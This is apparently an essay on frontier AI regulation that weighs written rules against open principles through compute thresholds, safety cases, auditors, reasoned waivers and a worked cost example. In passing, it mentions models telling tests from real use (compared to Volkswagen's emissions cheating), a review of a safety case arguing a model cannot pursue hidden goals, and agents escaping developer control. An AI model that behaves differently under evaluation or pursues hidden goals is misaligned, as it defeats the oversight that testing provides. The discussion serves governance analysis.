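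Only some parts of these decisions are alike enough to codify. Every developer can submit the same categories of information by the same deadline, and *From Principles to Rules* considers those categories ready to codify now. Testers can give each new model the same hacking tasks, at least until models solve them all. But a regulator judging the safeguards on an always-on agent learns little from having assessed a chatbot the year before.

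The saving on paperwork is also tiny next to the cost of a mistake. In the earlier invented example, a delay cost the company $300 million, 500 times what the rule saves on one decision. Kaplow's theory allows for this, because it holds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Knowing the requirement before training lets a developer plan its safeguards around it, rather than learn it on the day of release, when it can only wait.

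### What written rules offer

In June 2026, American developers could not find out what would satisfy the government, and Dean Ball thought the administration did not know either. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he complained that the government had imposed export controls on frontier models "with about 90 minutes' notice". Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had a stake in the matter, but the costs he describes are plausible. A developer recoups much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that developers can sell to the whole world.

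But investors gain little from a rule that officials replace every three months. *From Principles to Rules* also assumes that the few frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. That is probably true of them, but less so of the businesses that build on their models. Officials can still promise a deadline, a named decision-maker and a list of the evidence they want, since these promises do not go out of date when a better model appears.

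Rules also treat companies alike, at least formally. The government used a legal order against Anthropic but only made a request of OpenAI, and nobody outside could check whether the two companies' models differed enough to justify that. Identical treatment can also be unfair, because a developer that has never lost control of an agent has to meet the same conditions as one that has done so several times. Open principles let a regulator consider a company's record, but a rule could also set conditions based on that record, which weakens this objection.

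Political and commercial pressure is a harder problem. A company that negotiates its own case knows what a safeguard would cost and the regulator mostly doesn't, so the company has a reason to exaggerate the cost. Setting a limit beforehand leaves less to negotiate, but a law that requires approval also gives the government leverage, because it can withhold that approval. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cites China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American administration could likewise ask for protection against hacking at first and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

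The Chinese case is a good argument against letting regulators approve or refuse models on open-ended grounds. It is a weaker argument against narrow written criteria, because a regulator that may refuse a model only for failing a hacking test cannot lawfully refuse it over politics. Loesel prefers to keep the voluntary tests at the Commerce Department's centre, but those tests were already running when the government intervened in June.

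Outsiders can see when a company breaks a written rule, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But if a model passes the required test and then causes a disaster, the developer can blame the officials who chose the test. A developer with an open-ended duty to keep risk acceptable has no such defence, though *From Principles to Rules* warns that leaving companies to interpret the law can also create gaps in accountability.

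The need for a common minimum standard is a better argument than any of these, because good judgment inside one company cannot replace such a standard. If each company would be careful provided its rivals were too, they need a rule that binds them all. Companies have started asking for one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published in June. Around the same time, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. But a leading company may favour a standard that it already meets and its smaller rivals don't. An American standard also does not bind a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download.

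### What can go wrong with them

Rules written early may shut out uses that nobody has thought of yet. Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, makes this case in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He writes that thirty years ago no lawmaker or regulator expected the internet to produce large online markets and many small businesses, and that stricter regulation would have been disastrous. The comparison is limited, because early websites could not break into a hospital's network. Londoño also complains that an administration that panics at every advance in AI does not have much of a policy. He is right, and that is a reason to codify at least some decisions.

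A rule can also measure the wrong thing. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the duty depends on a single definition of uncertain scope, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason, and it suggests interpreting the duty according to its purpose. That would restore some of the case-by-case judgment that definitions usually replace. Still, critics can find the fault in a published definition and ask for a better one, which they can't do when an official privately decides that an incident is too minor to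 matter.

Companies may meet a rule's literal requirements while ignoring the danger it is meant to address, or design their products to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. An AI developer might get a similar result unintentionally, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Principles do not solve this problem, since a company that would game a rule can also interpret a vague duty in its own favour. *From Principles to Rules* concedes that companies' poor incentives could be an argument for either rules or principles. Testers can make gaming harder by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often, but developers then lose some of the predictability that rules are meant to provide.

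Thresholds based on training compute become less effective over time, even if no developer tries to evade them. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A developer that needs $10^{26}$ operations today, California's threshold, would need about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ in a year. After a little over two years, it would need less than $10^{25}$, the EU's threshold, and neither threshold would cover an equally dangerous model.

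In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. In a later essay, Ball adds that companies make many models, use some of them internally and may one day update them daily or even continuously. Regulating the company would cover research models that never go on sale. But it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model unless the definition of a large developer included that company.

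Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A fixed cost of $5 million is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California largely does, but this leaves some capable models uncovered. However, vague requirements may be worse for small firms than detailed ones, because large companies can afford lawyers to interpret them and have better access to the officials who apply them.

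For AI, the most serious objection to codified rules is that they are slow to revise. *From Principles to Rules* suggests deciding separately how specific each requirement should be in legislation, in regulations and in voluntary standards. A legislature could require developers to keep risk acceptable and let an agency choose the tests, so that replacing a test would not require a new law. But making a threshold quick to update also makes it quick to weaken, which was the worry about Anthropic's July change to its automated research threshold.

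### Fixed steps, open outcome

Several proposals codify only part of the decision. The simplest sets the procedure but not the result. Loesel describes one version, from Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which developers agree to give the Commerce Department's testing centre any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The testers look for threats and the government coordinates a response, but the developer decides which abilities count as materially new and when to launch. This needs no new law, but it needs testers who can finish in a few weeks and people in other agencies who can act on their findings.

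Ball's essay goes further and proposes private auditors, which a federal agency or council would license. They would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and how it uses AI to build more AI. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Even if certification were voluntary, a company without it might struggle to find insurance or sell to banks. The auditors would need top technical experts, salaries well above government pay scales and large amounts of computing power. Ball imagines separate bodies for hacking, biology and automated research.

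One weakness is that the auditors would hold companies only to their own promises. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that the companies are currently best placed to write good standards, and that auditors working inside several of them would learn enough to help write better ones. That seems likely if the auditors are independent. But if each company could choose and pay its own auditor, lenient auditors would get the business, so the licensing agency would need enough experts of its own to notice the leniency.

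### Thresholds with a review date

Xavier proposes that public bodies pair automatic triggers for stricter controls with regular reviews of incidents, near misses, changes to the model and how much the model now does without supervision. Xavier wants the arrangement to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It requires a permanent team to monitor what models can do, and senior officials who will approve the triggers and take responsibility for them.

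The drafters also have to decide whether the threshold expires or stays in force if the review is late. If it expires, companies that dislike it have a reason to stall the review. Keeping it in force until somebody replaces it may make them follow an outdated number for months, but it seems safer for dangers this serious and gives them a reason to help finish the review.

### Safety cases

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. The operator has to persuade the regulator, which leaves the operator free to choose how it makes the system safe. For a model with hacking abilities, the work might go like this:

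1. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a criminal or attacking a network on its own.
2. It estimates each risk, adds safeguards and states how much risk it considers acceptable.
3. It makes a claim about each danger, gives the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim.
4. Reviewers look for gaps and build arguments against the claim.
5. The developer updates the case whenever the model, its users or its safeguards change.

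Developers tend to neglect explaining why their evidence supports their safety claims. Even if a model fails every hacking test, someone still has to argue that the tests resemble real networks and that users will not get more out of the model than the testers did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this fault in one published example, where the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

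Their larger complaint is that work on AI safety cases usually starts when the model is finished. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as its test results. A safety case for an AI model should therefore also cover how the developer chose its training data and methods, and the developer should maintain it until the model goes out of use. If the developer merely collects reassuring results before a launch, safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk, from the start of development.

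*From Principles to Rules* suggests that regulators could require a safety case before each new frontier system goes into use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving in stages to a stricter requirement. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting. The stages give the government time to learn, and reviewing a run before it starts covers the danger of a model causing harm before release. But the safety case would have to rely heavily on forecasts, because the model would not exist yet.

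Reviewing a safety case takes specialist expertise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns an argument that a model cannot pursue hidden goals against its developers, recommends that a review team include people with experience of safety engineering in other industries, AI risk assessment or running evaluations. After an initial review, the team's leader assigns work to suit each person's background. Some might model the system while others develop counterarguments, and the team then reports on whether the argument is sound. A regulator that could afford only one reviewer would probably get a narrower check.

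*From Principles to Rules* argues that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than specifying them. That is often true, for the same reason that finding a flaw in a plan is easier than writing the plan, but it depends on the regulator having someone who can recognise flaws in those practices.

### Reasoned waivers

A rule with a waiver sets a default but lets an official depart from it by giving reasons. The US budget office already allows this for federal agencies' own AI. A similar rule for frontier models could require a delay whenever a test result passed a threshold, unless a named official signed and published an explanation of why release was safe enough.

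Such a rule needs an official senior enough to refuse a company, a technical adviser who did not work on the model, and outsiders who can judge the published reasons. It also needs someone to monitor how its definitions are applied, because a developer could avoid the rule by arguing that its test result did not count, much as federal agencies reclassified systems instead of seeking waivers.

### Capacity first, restrictions later

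In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate before they impose restrictions. Governments would start by requiring companies to report on their models and by protecting whistleblowers. They would also build up their own capacity to test models and write definitions that agencies can update without a new law. If evidence later justified restrictions, trained staff would be ready to apply them. Governments would need testers, lawyers and analysts who can handle confidential information securely, years before those staff are likely to use their full powers. Winter and Bullock expect the plan to cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little.

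The plan suits anyone who accepts its assumption that AI will probably do more good than harm. People who are less sure may think it comes too late, because building capacity takes years and a dangerous model could appear before the staff are in place. Recruits may also be hard to keep if they have no decisions to make. *From Principles to Rules* also calls for urgent hiring, but would immediately impose a broad duty to make frontier systems safe. More detailed rules would follow as regulators and companies learned what works, and companies would at least be accountable for the broad duty until then.

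### One unclear result, three procedures

Suppose that half of new models are dangerous and take over a simulated network in 20% of attempts, while the other half are milder and succeed in 5%. With the costs and chances of harm from the earlier example, delaying a dangerous model gains $450 million on average, and delaying a milder one loses $200 million. If a new model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, there is a 42% chance that it is dangerous.

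A strict threshold might require a delay after two or more successes. The delay then gains $73 million on average, so it is worthwhile on this evidence, though 58% of the time it holds back a milder model with no benefit. If the model had succeeded only once, the company could have released it, despite a 13% chance that it was dangerous. The threshold also does not depend on how the model succeeded, even though both successes might have relied on a flaw that real networks no longer have.

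An official with open discretion can ask an expert to read the records of all 20 attempts. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the official always follows the advice, the average gain rises to $159 million. But the official may be under pressure to allow the launch. If he ignores two-thirds of the expert's warnings, the average gain falls to $53 million, which is less than under the strict threshold. Discretion produces a higher average gain than the threshold only if he heeds at least 46% of the warnings.

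Under the waiver rule, the model stays on hold unless the official publishes reasons for releasing it. Suppose preparing and checking those reasons takes a quarter of the full delay and costs $75 million. The result depends on whether having to publish them makes the official more careful.

| Procedure | Average gain if the official ignores 10% of warnings | Average gain if he ignores two-thirds |
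|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | $73 million | $73 million |
| Open discretion | $143 million | $53 million |
| Reasoned waiver | $97 million | Loss of $11 million |

If an official would ignore two-thirds of warnings in private but only a tenth in public, the waiver is better than both discretion and the strict threshold. If he would behave the same way in both cases, the waiver is always worse than discretion, because it adds paperwork for the company without changing the decision. The waiver beats the strict threshold only if he ignores fewer than about 23% of warnings. It also only lets him relax the rule, so he could not hold back a model that succeeded once but looked dangerous to the expert. Letting him tighten the default as well, with published reasons, would fix that.

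### Do weak institutions need rules most?

The best evidence that the effects of stricter rules depend on institutional capacity comes from road building. For *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 1,200 professionals about how 187 countries would buy a hypothetical $2.5 million road resurfacing job. Across all the countries, stricter laws were not related to the honesty of the process or the quality of the work. However, they were associated with better results in countries with low public-sector capacity and worse results in those with high capacity. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack the natural experiments used in some narrower studies.

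One explanation for the pattern comes from a model of a buyer choosing between two builders. Under a strict rule, the buyer has to accept the lowest bid. With discretion, the buyer may exclude a builder for poor quality. An honest official uses that freedom to keep out bad builders, while a corrupt one excludes the better builder in return for a bribe from the other. The strict rule therefore helps where bribery is easy but does harm where it is rare. It seems to help even where officials follow it imperfectly, because in the low-capacity countries the laws tended to be stricter than actual practice.

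An equally reasonable argument is that weak institutions will write and apply rules badly. *From Principles to Rules* points out that policymakers have to know what good behaviour looks like before they can require it, and much of the knowledge about frontier AI is inside the companies. American nuclear regulators could begin with specific rules because they had inherited expertise from the military programme that first developed the technology, but AI regulators have inherited no comparable expertise.

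The two arguments are about different weaknesses. In the road model, a weak institution has officials who are easy to bribe, and the rule works because anyone can see which bid is lowest. It would not help honest officials who could not read the bids. An AI agency may have both problems, since a company or a president can put pressure on it and it can also be unable to judge a test. The United States is strong on the researchers' main measure of capacity, a country's level of education and skills, which would favour discretion, but it looks much weaker when judged by the budget of its AI testing centre.

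Most rules that protect against pressure are easy to write. A government can require officials to record their meetings with companies, meet a deadline, publish the reasons for their decisions and let testers disagree in writing. These rules take little knowledge of AI to write, so even a weak agency could adopt them now.

Technical thresholds are different, because an agency that cannot judge a test cannot judge whether the threshold is in the right place. It could copy a threshold from a stronger institution, as New York copied most of California's law, and use the British institute's free testing software. That would probably be better than inventing its own threshold, but the agency would also copy any mistakes, and it would still need someone who could tell when the threshold was out of date.
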